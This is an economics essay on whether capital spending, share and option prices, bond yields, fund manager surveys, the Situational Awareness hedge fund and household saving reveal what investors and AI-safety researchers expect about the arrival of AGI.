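The large cloud companies sell advertising, office software and groceries as well as AI, which makes their share prices even harder to interpret. Wachter and Wachter look at their spending instead. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 total $755 billion, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. The 2026 figure is 2.4 percent of American GDP, compared with about 1.5 percent at the peak of the telecommunications boom in the late 1990s.

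To maximise profit, a company builds data centres until the last one only just pays for itself. In the paper's model, if AI becomes 2.7 times as productive, companies profit most by owning 2.7 times as many data centres. The amount they build therefore shows how productive their managers think AI has become.

The paper assumes that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year and that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced what had worn out, which implies that the companies owned $620 billion of equipment. To own 2.7 times as much, they would have to spend $155 billion on replacements and about $1,050 billion on additional equipment in the first year, then about $420 billion on replacements in each of the next three years. The total is roughly $2.45 trillion, which matches the five companies' actual and expected spending from 2024 to 2027. Wachter and Wachter therefore conclude that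 managers are behaving as if AI had become about 2.7 times as productive.

On its own, this jump would raise GDP by about 5 percent by 2030. To allow for further progress, the paper assumes a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and the same chance again in 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI's share of the economy | Extra GDP by 2030 | Extra growth per year |
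|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 8% | 5% | 0.8 points |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 19% | 20% | 2.8 points |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 39% | 58% | 8.3 points |

Wachter and Wachter chose the even chance to represent complete uncertainty, and the spending data neither support nor contradict it. Only the moderate scenario follows from the companies' spending. Even the paper's "singularity" scenario adds far less than the 30 percent growth in Chow and colleagues' definition of aligned transformative AI.

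The paper uses share prices to study the years after 2030. In May 2026 the companies in the S&P 500 paid dividends of 1.06 percent of their share prices. If investors want a real return of about 8 percent (a safe yield of 2.7 percent plus an equity premium of 5 percent), dividends have to grow by nearly 7 percent a year to make up the rest. Jumps the size of the first would produce this growth if there were a 4 percent chance of one each year.

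This is the least convincing step. American companies return much of their profit by buying back their own shares, so dividends understate what shareholders receive, and counting the buybacks would lower the growth needed. The step also assumes that the return investors want stays fixed while expected growth rises. In the paper's own model of interest rates, where θ is 1, the price of the whole market does not depend on how fast the economy will grow, so a high market price could not be evidence of a coming boom.

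In the model's most extreme version, AI makes up the whole economy and investors see a 4 percent chance of a jump every year. With risk aversion of 3, the safe rate rises only from 3.6 to 4.2 percent, while the equity premium rises from 0.4 to 3.5 percent. With AI's share of the economy as in the three scenarios, the safe rate rises by 0.2 to 0.6 points. According to the paper, faster growth would also make American government debt safer, which could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise in Treasury yields. Investors could therefore expect several enormous advances in AI over the coming decades without anyone being able to tell from the bond market.

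All this assumes that managers are investing sensibly. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers could be caught up in a bubble, like those at the companies that laid too much optical fibre in the 1990s. Companies may also overspend because each hopes to win the whole market. Wachter and Wachter apply the calculation to each company separately, as if it expected to be the only survivor, and find that the required rise in productivity ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* calls the spending a good measure of what AI firms believe, but notes that the results depend on assumptions about market power and the odds of a boom.

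The spending also depends partly on share prices. The paper bases its estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on computing that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to buy, and they can keep those promises only while investors will fund them. If investors lost confidence, as they can in Caballero's model, the spending would fall, and the same calculation would give a much smaller rise in productivity even though the technology had not changed.

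### Shares as insurance against AI

Share prices can also exaggerate the chance of AGI, because people who fear for their wages may buy AI shares as protection. *Hedging the Singularity* quantifies this effect. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the outline and a preface, and AI agents running on Claude produced the model, the calculations and most of the text. He then corrected a few errors by hand. Chen warns in the preface that the proposition about when households would choose to block AI, one of three in the paper, is wrong as written. The results on share prices don't depend on that proposition.

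The model assumes a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI. When the leap happens, total consumption rises by half, but the typical investor's share of it halves, so her spending falls by a quarter. AI companies' dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by a fifth. With θ at 4, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to her after the leap as before. AI stocks therefore pay out most when she most needs the money, so she will pay a high price for them.

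| Chance of a leap each year | Chance that a leap causes extinction | Price of AI shares (times yearly dividends) | Price of other shares (times yearly dividends) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Without any chance of a leap, both kinds of share would cost about 9.5 times their dividends. A 1 percent yearly chance of a leap nearly triples the price of AI shares. A risk of extinction narrows the gap between the two kinds of share. Anyone who read the prices as a plain forecast would estimate the yearly chance of a leap at about 3 percent, three times what investors in the model believe.

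The size of the effect depends on the strong dislike of risk that a θ of 4 implies. The model's price levels are also unrealistic (the S&P 500 traded at about 94 times its dividends in May 2026), so only the comparison between the two kinds of share is informative. The paper notes that the Nasdaq index has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but faster profit growth could explain that even if investors don't want the shares as insurance.

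The premium would also largely disappear if ordinary investors could buy the private companies that stand to gain most. Anthropic's listing should therefore have lowered the price of other AI shares a little by giving savers another way to protect themselves. AI shares did fall in November 2026, but investors had also started to doubt that spending on data centres would pay off.

### Options on shares and contracts on AGI

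A share price is an average over everything that might happen to a company, while option prices give information about particular outcomes. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price on or before a given date, so it pays off only if the share ends above that price. Suppose an investor buys the right to purchase a share at $300 and sells someone else the right to purchase it at $310. She receives $10 if the share ends above $310 and nothing if it ends below $300. If the pair of options costs her 40 cents, the implied risk-neutral probability that the share ends above roughly $300 is about 4 percent.

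Repeating this for many prices gives a probability for each range of outcomes. As with options on interest rates, a minority of traders who expected AGI might produce a second peak, here far above the current price. A long, thin tail would not be evidence of such a minority, because volatile shares often rise steeply for ordinary reasons. A share with a yearly volatility of 50 percent has roughly a 4 percent risk-neutral chance of tripling within two years, even if no trader expects AGI.

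A more serious limit is that options on single companies that trade on American exchanges rarely run for more than about three years. Their prices could reflect a belief that AGI will arrive by 2029, but they contain almost no information about 2040, and forecasters disagree mostly about later years. A trader who expects AGI in the 2030s would have to keep buying new options and lose money on each one that expired worthless.

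Options might also be correctly priced for most investors and still cheap for a few. A commenter on Chow and colleagues' post argued that donors who want to influence how AI turns out should value money most in futures where AGI arrives soon. Options on AI, chip and data-centre companies pay off in those futures. If a donor thinks a dollar would do three times as much good in those futures, an option with a 5 percent chance of paying off is worth about as much to her as one with a 15 percent chance is to an ordinary investor. But such donors are probably too few to change the price.

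The price of a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by a certain date can overstate the probability of AGI when that date is years away, because betting against it ties up money. Suppose a contract with four years left costs 5 cents. A sceptic who is certain that AGI won't arrive in time can pay 95 cents now to receive $1 in four years, a return of 1.3 percent a year. If she can earn 4 percent in a safe account, she has no reason to bet until the contract costs more than about 14 cents. A handful of enthusiasts could therefore keep the price at 10 cents for more than a year, even if everyone else was certain that AGI wouldn't arrive in time.

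An exchange can remove this bias by paying interest on the money that traders deposit, but it still has to decide what counts as AGI. If the contract pays when a company announces that it has built AGI, the price depends partly on how much the company wants to make that announcement. A panel of judges would be better, but traders would have to guess how the judges will apply a definition that experts dispute. The contract's price would also need the same correction as share prices for the value of money after AGI.

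## What professional investors say and hold

Share and option prices depend both on what investors believe about AI and on how much they would value money in each possible future. Surveys, published research and portfolios are more direct evidence of whether professional investors think about AGI at all. In 2023 a hedge fund trader told Halperin and colleagues that nobody in interest-rate markets talked about AI causing a huge rise in growth. By late 2026 investors talked about AI constantly, but mostly about whether companies were spending too much on it.

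### What fund managers tell Bank of America

Bank of America surveys fund managers around the world every month. The November 2026 survey covered 169 managers with $461 billion in total, according to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades*. The share who thought companies were investing too much exceeded the share who thought they were investing too little by a record 38 percentage points. Managers who held more technology shares than usual still outnumbered those who held fewer, but the gap shrank from 37 to 12 percentage points in a month, the sharpest fall since 2006.

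In August 2025, 41 percent of fund managers said AI shares were in a bubble and 52 percent said they were not, according to interactive investor's *Fund managers stay bullish despite tariff and AI fears*. By that November, 53 percent saw a bubble, and Bank of Scotland's *Fund managers remain bullish despite bubble fears and overvalued markets* reports that the same share thought AI was already raising productivity. At least 6 percent must have believed both, and both can be true, as they were in the 1840s when British investors overpaid for railways that did change the country.

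Bank of America's question about overinvestment is presumably about company investment in general, since the data start in 2005 (Cingari, 2026, *AI Spending Bubble Fear Just Hit An All-Time High, BofA Survey Shows*), though headlines often present it as a question about AI. The bank's strategists did, however, blame the "magnitude & financing of the AI capex boom" for the change of mood, as Asianet Newsable's *BofA Survey Finds Most Fund Managers Now Worried About Overinvestment* reports.

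Journalists who covered these surveys between August 2025 and November 2026 mention no question about AGI, and none about growth more than a year ahead. The closest question is about the world economy over the next twelve months. One possible answer is a "boom", which Webull's *Optimism on the Economy Is at a Record* (2026) defines as above-trend growth with above-trend inflation. The share expecting a boom reached 47 percent in October 2026, the highest since February 2022, and fell to 41 percent in November, according to Teleborsa's *BofA, gestori hanno ridotto l'esposizione al settore tech nella misura più ampia* (2026). A manager who expected growth slightly above trend would give the same answer as one who expected 30 percent growth.

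The other questions also do little to identify managers who expect AGI:

| Question | Recent answer | What a manager who expects AGI by 2035 might say |
|---|---|---|
| Are AI shares in a bubble? | 53% yes (November 2025) | Yes or no, depending on which companies she thinks will profit |
| Are companies investing too much? | Net 38% yes (November 2026) | Probably no |
| Is AI already raising productivity? | 53% yes (November 2025) | Yes, like most of her colleagues |
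| What will the world economy do in the next year? | 41% expect a boom (November 2026) | The same as anyone else, since 2035 is too far off |
| What is the biggest risk to markets? | 34% an AI bubble, 31% a credit crisis at the large cloud companies (November 2026) | Perhaps a catastrophe caused by AI |

Economists who make long-term forecasts at least have to consider the next decade. The American forecasters mentioned earlier have become more hopeful about productivity since 2023, but they raised their ten-year forecast by only half a percentage point. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin said that 5 percent GDP growth would be "astounding", since growth in the late 1990s boom reached only about 4 percent. Growth of 30 percent is so far outside this range that surveyors would have to ask about it specifically to find anyone who expected it.

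The survey also poorly represents the people who set bond yields. The managers oversee $461 billion, equal to about 1.4 percent of American government debt, which Kung and colleagues value at $32.1 trillion. Most of the questions are about shares and the economy.

### What bond managers and banks publish

PIMCO has published one of the more detailed analyses of AI and interest rates by a large investor. It looked at 43 days since January 2023 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek released a significant model. It measured how much each day changed the real interest rate that bond prices imply for a five-year loan starting in five years, a common stand-in for the neutral rate. The rate rose by about 100 basis points over the whole period but fell by a total of about 100 on the release days, so it must have risen by about 200 on the other days.

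The average fall was 2.3 basis points a day. If the rate normally moves by about 6 basis points a day, the changes on 43 random days would typically total about 40 basis points in either direction, and a total at least as far from zero as −100 would occur by chance about 1% of the time. This is stronger evidence than Andrews and Farboodi's long windows provide, because less unrelated news arrives in a single day. But the result depends on which releases PIMCO counted as significant. The list includes DeepSeek, whose models are open, and Björkegren found that yields rose around open releases.

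PIMCO suggests that workers who fear for their jobs save more and buy safe assets. It adds that share prices imply a narrow group of winners, unlike in the late 1990s, when most workers' incomes rose. It also accepts Kung and colleagues' argument that growth would improve the government's finances. But PIMCO attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases to the term premium. Only the other half can reflect lower expected short-term rates, so the evidence that AI lowers the neutral rate is about half as strong as the full fall implies.

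PIMCO sells bond funds, and its clients make money when yields fall, so its view that AI could be "bond-bullish over the medium term" is a convenient one, though its clients would lose money if it were wrong. More important for AGI timelines, PIMCO considers neither explosive growth nor extinction. Its analysts have thought hard about AI, and they are asking whether the neutral rate will be somewhat higher or lower, within the range that central banks usually discuss.

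When the first study by Andrews and Farboodi appeared, Risk.net, which derivatives traders read, reported in *Rates investors unmoved by stories of AI bliss, or doom* that investors in US bonds seemed unconvinced that generative AI was transformative. Most share forecasts cover only the next year. Mint reports that in November 2026, Goldman Sachs strategists expected the S&P 500 to rise 17 percent in twelve months, and Morgan Stanley's team thought the spending boom could make 2027 "the year to embrace risk".

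### The Citrini essay of February 2026

On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, an investment research firm with a popular newsletter, published an essay written as a memo from June 2028. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises the story. Companies replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers with AI agents, spend the savings on more AI, and then lay off more people. Those people stop spending and default on their mortgages. Unemployment reaches 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 falls 38 percent. Output keeps rising, but Citrini calls it "Ghost GDP" because the money goes to the owners of computing power instead of consumers. The preface, reprinted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the essay "a scenario, not a prediction".

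The next day, the S&P 500 was down 1 percent by early afternoon, according to Bloomberg's *Stocks Get Hit on AI, Tariff Jitters as Bonds Rise*. Shares in businesses threatened in the scenario fell much further. American Express lost 7.6 percent, the delivery company DoorDash 6.6 percent and the investment firm Blackstone 5.6 percent. The ten-year Treasury yield dropped 6 basis points to 4.02 percent.

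The essay coincided with other news. On the Friday before, the Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs, and the White House had then announced plans to replace them with a 15 percent levy on all imports. IBM's shares had their worst day since 2000, but The Edge Singapore links that to Anthropic's announcement that its coding tool could modernise the old software that runs on IBM's computers. For weeks, investors had also been selling shares in companies that AI might displace. During an earlier wave of this selling, on 12 February, the ten-year yield had fallen by 8 basis points, though a report in Fortune (2026) attributed part of the fall to weak home sales. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the dip after the essay may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

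Halperin took the episode as a remarkable demonstration of how far ahead markets look, because much of a share's value comes from payments ten or twenty years away. But the essay built its story from public information, and under the efficient market hypothesis such a story should not move prices much. If it did, either many investors had not thought the scenario through, or they sold because they expected other investors to be frightened. Both explanations fit the criticisms of the 2023 post better than they fit the post's own argument. The essay also looked only two years ahead, so the reaction to it is weak evidence that investors can price in events in the 2040s.

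Halperin argues that the essay itself breaks a basic rule of accounting. One person's spending is another's income, so the income from the extra output has to go to somebody, and somebody has to buy what the economy produces. He thinks economists need mathematics to keep such stories consistent. Within days, Frank Flight, an analyst at the large trading firm Citadel Securities, made a similar objection. He argued that the spiral can happen only if wages collapse and the owners of capital spend none of their profits.

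The accounting rule holds even in a depression, because output falls until it matches what people are willing to buy. It rules out "Ghost GDP", in which output keeps growing without buyers, but not a recession caused by mass layoffs. Such a recession would be close to the demand bottleneck that the BIS simulated. David Beckworth, who interviewed Halperin, said that the economist Alex Imas had worked through several models of this kind and found that they needed extreme assumptions, including that governments would do nothing. Lichtenberg describes a milder precedent, the "Engels' pause", a period during Britain's industrial revolution when output per person grew while wages stagnated.

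Flight's other arguments are a rare published explanation by a large trading firm of why it does not expect AI to transform the economy soon. He pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11 percent in a year and that the share of people using generative AI at work every day was hardly changing. He also argued that replacing office workers would take vastly more computing power than companies now use, and that demand would raise its price until people were cheaper for some tasks. These are good reasons to doubt a collapse by 2028 but much weaker reasons to doubt AGI by 2045, because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and would have two decades to build more.

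### A fund built on AGI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted rapid progress towards AGI in his long 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, then started a hedge fund with the same name. According to the German article *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026), he launched it with his partner Carl Shulman and about $225 million. Goldman's *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (2025) put its size at $1.5 billion by October 2025. The fund gained 193 percent in 2025 and 439 percent in the first half of 2026. At its peak in July 2026 it had about $45 billion, counting borrowed money and stakes in private companies.

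Aschenbrenner's main bet was that AI would need enormous amounts of chips, power and data centres. At the end of June his fund reported $20.24 billion of holdings to the US securities regulator. According to Asianet Newsable's *AMD, BE, CRWV In Focus* (2026), the largest were $5.7 billion of SanDisk and $5.6 billion of Micron, which both make memory chips.

The fund held roughly four dollars of shares for every dollar of its own money. In July, AI shares fell and it lost 67 percent. With that much borrowing, a drop of about 17 percent in the shares it held would be enough to cause that loss. Its banks demanded more collateral, and on 30 July it sold most of its listed shares to Ken Griffin's hedge fund Citadel at a discount. Those shares rose by 20 percent or more that day. Semafor compared the collapse to that of Archegos, an investment firm that failed in 2021 after borrowing heavily to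 buy shares in a few companies. The collapse also closely resembles the mechanism in Shleifer and Vishny's model, with banks in place of nervous clients.

Jane Street was one of the investors that suffered. In 2023 a reader of Chow and colleagues' post had assumed that a Jane Street trader who expected transformative AI would have to leave and raise money to bet on it. By 2026 the firm itself had a stake in a fund run on that belief, and had invested early in Anthropic and the data-centre company CoreWeave. Fortune (2026) reported that the fund's troubles hit Jane Street as it was preparing to sell $14.6 billion of bonds.

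Aschenbrenner blamed the borrowing and kept his forecast. In a letter of 24 November, he wrote that market prices reflected only a fraction of the progress he expected. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) reports that his fund thought Anthropic's annualized revenue could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion if growth met more obstacles. The higher figure is about fifteen times the $81 billion that one analyst estimated for October 2026. Analysts on average expected total revenue of $130 billion in 2027. When revenue is growing, the annualized rate at the end of a year is higher than that year's total, but this explains only part of the gap.

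#### What the filings leave out

Large investment managers in the United States must report their US-listed shares and some options every quarter on Form 13F. They have up to 45 days to file, so the information can be out of date. Situational Awareness filed its list for June on 14 August, two weeks after selling most of the shares on it.

The totals can also mislead. The fund reported $13.68 billion for March 2026, but *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) shows that $8.46 billion of this was put options on AI chip companies. Put options gain value when the share price falls, and the form lists them at the value of the shares they cover, which is usually far more than the buyer paid. The form doesn't show whether the fund bought them to protect its other holdings or to bet against chip makers.

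At the end of September, the fund reported holding about $530 million of shares, most of it in the Australian data-centre company SharonAI, and call options on shares worth about $1 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026). The $530 million was only about a twentieth of the fund's roughly $10 billion, which was mostly in private companies that the form leaves out.

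Managers don't report government bonds or short positions on the form either, so it doesn't show whether a fund is betting on higher interest rates. But the investor letter says the fund closed all its short positions after July and repaid its loans, so it was probably not shorting Treasuries in the autumn of 2026.

Even if the fund had bet against bonds, the effect on yields would have been tiny. The fund's entire $45 billion at its peak equalled 0.14 percent of the value of American government debt, and $10 billion equals 0.03 percent. Shorting $10 billion of thirty-year zero-coupon bonds would add less than half a percent to the risk bondholders already carry, by the earlier estimate of that risk. People who expect AGI have more capital in total than this fund, but its history suggests that they prefer shares and private stakes to betting against bonds.

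### How many professionals price AGI

Professional investors have very likely considered AGI by now, though in 2023 it was still plausible to claim they never had. Since then, an AGI-themed fund has grown to $45 billion and nearly failed, and Wall Street has spent a week arguing about an essay on AI and mass unemployment. Investors in AI companies also react to news about the pace of progress. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) lists fears that AI development would slow, after remarks by Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, among the causes of the autumn sell-off. An index of chip shares fell 27 percent between early October and mid-November, though investors were also worried about debt, the midterm elections and the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

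A narrower version of the claim probably still holds for bonds. Bond managers now study AI, but PIMCO treats it as one influence on an ordinary neutral rate, and the most prominent AGI fund holds companies instead of betting on interest rates. Low yields are somewhat better evidence against AGI within a few years than they were in 2023, because more of the investors who set them have heard the case for AGI arriving that soon, and some have answered it. The evidence about the 2040s has improved much less. Bank of America could help by asking fund managers for the probability that the world economy will grow by more than 10 percent in any year before 2045. Low yields would reflect a considered judgement if most said 1 percent, but not if most had no answer.

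## How people who expect AGI soon save, borrow and invest

According to the 2023 theory, people who expect transformative AI soon should spend more and save less, and some of them do. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, thinks there is a better than even chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. In October 2026 he said he had paid nothing into his 401(k), the standard American workplace retirement account, for a decade (IBTimes UK, *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*, 2026). Others who expect transformative AI soon save more than they used to, because they expect to lose their wages to AI and still have bills to pay.

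### One arrival date, opposite plans

Suppose a woman of 30 earns $50,000 a year after tax, plans to work for 40 more years and expects to live for 50. She earns no interest, will get no state pension, cares equally about every year of her life and has a θ of 1. Without AGI, she will earn $2 million over her career, so she can spend $40,000 a year for life and saves $10,000 a year until she retires. Now suppose she becomes certain that AGI will arrive in exactly ten years. The table shows what she does until then.

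| What she expects after ten years | Spends each year | Saves each year |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Extinction | $50,000 | $0 |
| Abundance for everyone | $50,000 | $0 |
| Her wage disappears and nobody supports her | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Her wage disappears and she gets $20,000 a year in benefits | $26,000 | $24,000 |
| 50% extinction, 50% lost wage without support | $16,700 | $33,300 |
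| 90% extinction, 10% lost wage without support | $35,700 | $14,300 |

The arrival date is the same in every row except the first, yet her saving ranges from nothing to four-fifths of her pay. If she expects extinction or abundance, she saves nothing and would borrow if anyone would lend to her. If she expects to lose her wage, she has to live for fifty years on ten years of earnings, and AGI would give her a reason to save less than she does now only if benefits replaced at least three-quarters of that wage.

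Even a small chance of surviving without a wage has a large effect on saving. A woman who is 90 percent sure that everyone will die still saves more than she would without AGI, because forty years of poverty would be much worse than ten years of thrift. At about 94 percent, her fear of death and her fear of poverty cancel out, and she saves the same $10,000 as she would without AGI. Nobody could tell from her savings alone that she expects it.

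### The advice and the beliefs behind it

Elon Musk said on a podcast in January 2026 that if his predictions about AI came true, "saving for retirement will be irrelevant" (Briefly, *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?*). Musk expects abundance and Soares fears extinction, but either belief is a reason to stop saving. Olivia Mitchell, of the Wharton business school's pension research centre, objected that nothing guarantees that everyone will share in the new wealth, according to the Swedish news site Dagens PS (*AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*).

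A milder version is common among effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a post on their forum, recommends saving less and donating much of the difference. The post argues that if AI goes well, holidays and other pleasures will be cheaper afterwards, but it will be too late to prevent a catastrophe. Spending the money on holidays has about the same effect on interest rates as giving it to a charity that spends it at once, because either way nobody lends it. The post makes an exception for futures in which savings become more valuable, but suggests that being able to change course quickly would probably be worth even more.

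Others on the same sites think giving up retirement saving altogether goes too far. A reply to *Rational retirement plans*, on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that short timelines may justify saving less but that reaching old age with no savings would be very bad. In a discussion under *How much should EAs save for retirement*, someone who once thought global risks made a pension pointless now regrets starting one late. That person recommends contributing even just 3 to 5 percent of salary, partly because employers often match it.

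Employer matching can make a retirement account worthwhile even for someone who will need the money soon. Suppose a worker pays in $1,000 and her employer adds another $1,000. If she later withdraws the $2,000, losing 22 percent to income tax and 10 percent to the usual American penalty for early withdrawal, she keeps $1,360. She would have kept $780 if she had taken the $1,000 as pay. She may have to change jobs before the plan lets her withdraw the money. A comment on *No one in my org puts money in their pension* adds that American courts and benefit offices often disregard retirement accounts when they work out what a person can pay. Pension contributions are therefore a poor measure of what people believe about AGI, because people have good reasons to keep contributing whatever they expect.

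Long fixed-rate loans make sense for people who expect extinction, abundance or a jump in interest rates. During the 2023 debate, one commenter wrote that cheap thirty-year mortgages attracted many investors he knew who expected transformative AI soon. The same loan is dangerous for someone who expects to lose her job. A $300,000 mortgage at 6 percent costs about $21,600 a year, and after ten years she would still owe $251,000. If she had no wage by then, she could keep the house only if she had invested other money in something that AI made more valuable.

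This fear of losing wages while owners of capital get richer is the usual reason for holding AI shares, and it also drives the race to own capital in Maresca's 2025 model. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, told Business Insider that he saves more than before because he may struggle to earn a living later. Dagens PS reports that he owns shares in the data-centre companies CoreWeave and Nebius and the memory-chip makers Micron and SK Hynix, and keeps about half of his investments in broad global index funds. If AI disappoints, he expects to lose money on the shares but to have many years of salary to make up the loss. This reasoning is sound for most workers, but less so for someone whose job depends on AI spending, because she could lose both her salary and the money in her shares in a crash.

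If the woman in the example expects her shares to rise tenfold when AGI arrives, whether she changes her saving depends on θ. If θ is 1, she would still save $40,000 a year and be ten times richer later. If θ is 2, she would cut her saving to about $28,000 a year.

People who expect disorder have reason to hold cash. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said in Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) that he was not paying into his 401(k) because he thought the long-run risk of catastrophe was substantial and wanted to be able to reach his money. This doesn't mean he had stopped saving, and if he kept the same amount in a bank, he would still be lending it to somebody.

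Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a century at 99.9 percent unless people change course. He saves as much as he can so that he won't be poor in the remaining 0.1 percent of futures. In the ten-year example, a 0.1 percent chance of surviving without a wage would justify saving only about $200 a year with θ at 1, and about $5,600 with θ at 2. But Yampolskiy's estimate covers a century, and he may well expect to retire before the danger arrives. The commenter who described investors' mortgages gave a more hopeful reason for investing. He argued that governments that wanted to build AGI would need capital, so they would have reason to promise to pay investors afterwards.

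### What surveys of households find

The best American evidence comes from Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler's 2026 Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study, *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*. They added questions to a national survey of about 1,300 heads of household in December 2024 and December 2025, and analysed the answers of those who had jobs. The share who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the coming year rose from 11 to 21 percent. About 10 percent of respondents in the second survey feared losing their own job to AI.

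Workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than other workers to expect to save less, after controlling for income, personal characteristics and whether their saving had already fallen. This surprised the researchers, because fear of unemployment usually gives people a reason to save more. They suggest that worried workers may already be short of money. Among workers who could afford less than a year earlier, 35 percent expected to save less, compared with 11 percent of the others. The effect of AI worries shrank when the study controlled for whether workers could afford less.

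For interest rates, it matters that Chapleau and colleagues define saving as income that people neither spend nor invest, because a worker who moved money from a savings account into AI shares could count as saving less. The effect is also tiny for the economy as a whole. If 10 percent of workers are worried and worry makes 8 percent of them expect to save less, AI has changed the saving plans of fewer than one worker in a hundred. Each survey included at most about 130 worried people, so the 8 percent figure is uncertain.

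Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi, in *Threats of AI?*, found the opposite among workers in Luxembourg. Those who saw a greater risk from AI and other new technology paid more into voluntary pension plans, and the effect came mainly from people who typically have less secure jobs. They used instrumental variables, a method meant to isolate differences in fear that have no other link to saving. Their result may be compatible with the Boston one, because pension contributions are investments, which the Boston definition leaves out. In the euro area, Dimou, Dossche and colleagues (2026) found that households who were less certain about their finances spent less and saved more, though the researchers did not ask about AI.

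Most of this evidence comes from surveys, and payroll records would be better. CBS News' *Americans are reducing their retirement savings. That's a "warning sign," experts say* (2026) reports, using figures from the payroll company Dayforce, that full-time workers cut their retirement contributions from 9.2 percent of pay in 2024 to 8.9 percent in 2025. Dayforce attributes the drop to the cost of living. Only Gen Z, the youngest workers, increased their contributions, from 5.9 to 6.2 percent of pay.

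Gen Z is also the generation most worried about AI. In a survey by the pension company TIAA, 51 percent of them said AI threatened their ability to save for retirement, 11 points above the national average, according to *Just a few years into working, Gen Z is already the most anxious generation* (Fore, 2026). Young people's contributions also tend to rise with their pay, so fear of AI may not be what made them save.

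An experiment could separate the effect of fear on saving from other influences. Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI*, collected 4,144 survey responses from full-time workers in America and Japan. They told one randomly chosen group that AI could replace 14 percent of jobs and another that it could replace 47 percent. People changed their forecasts of job losses, and Americans who came to expect more replacement also expected weaker demand for workers in the short term. The questions covered growth, inflation, investment and people's own jobs. The highest answer for economic growth was "more than 5.0%", so the survey could not identify anyone who expected 30 percent growth. Asking the same groups how much they planned to save would be a fairly cheap test of the interest-rate theory.

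### What believers say they do

Workers can worry about their jobs without expecting AGI, and the evidence about people who do expect it is much weaker. In late 2026 Business Insider interviewed six AI safety experts about their finances. The table draws on Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* and Dagens PS.

| Expert | What he expects from AI | What he does |
|---|---|---|
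| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century, unless humanity changes course | Saves as much as possible |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Still plans for retirement, partly for peace of mind |
| David Krueger | More than 50% chance of extinction, perhaps within five years | Spends no time planning a pension, and has chosen not to have children |
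| Nate Soares | More than 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Has stopped paying into his 401(k) |
| Adam Gleave | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more and buys AI shares |
| Andreas Kirsch | A disaster on the scale of Covid-19 is quite likely within five years without precautions | Has changed nothing |

Four of the six people interviewed save as much as before or more. Six interviews are anecdotes, and a journalist chose the people, but the interviews are still a useful check because hardly anyone takes the risk more seriously than these six. The two who have given up on pensions also expect extinction soonest, which gives the theory some support. But even Soares has changed less than the theory implies. Under the log-utility spending rule, someone who sees a 50 percent chance of extinction every ten years should spend nearly 8 percent of her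 wealth each year. That would probably mean emptying her old retirement accounts, and Soares says he still has his.

In a reply to *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one person compares the experience to a terminal diagnosis. The writer still saves for retirement but spends more freely, throws more parties and donates only to work on reducing extinction risk. Marketplace interviewed Sharon Korinek and her husband Anton, an economist who studies AI. They took an unusually expensive holiday, and they were saving nothing for their children's college because they did not expect the children to go. These households have changed what they save for, but it is unclear whether they save much less in total.

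People who change their finances because they expect AGI soon may also be unusual. When a Business Insider newsletter asked readers whether they trusted AI enough to stop saving, only 6 percent of the roughly 200 who replied said they would let AI take care of the future. The respondents chose to answer, so the figure is weak evidence about the public.

Expecting AGI soon may change people's education more than their saving. Joshua Clymer, who thought AI would probably replace most jobs within twenty years, left Columbia University after two years to work at the Center for AI Safety. A colleague there had left Stanford for similar reasons. In the Huntington's disease study, people ended their education early because they expected to die young. Fear for one's wages can therefore cut education short as fear of death can, though the two fears have opposite effects on saving.

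### What this means for bond yields

If even people who expect AGI soon barely change their saving, low yields are weak evidence of what people expect about AGI. Their total saving might also hardly change if half of them saved less because they feared extinction and the other half saved more because they feared for their wages. Professional investors cannot easily make yields reflect expectations about AGI if, as Jakob argued, their bets depend on ordinary savers.

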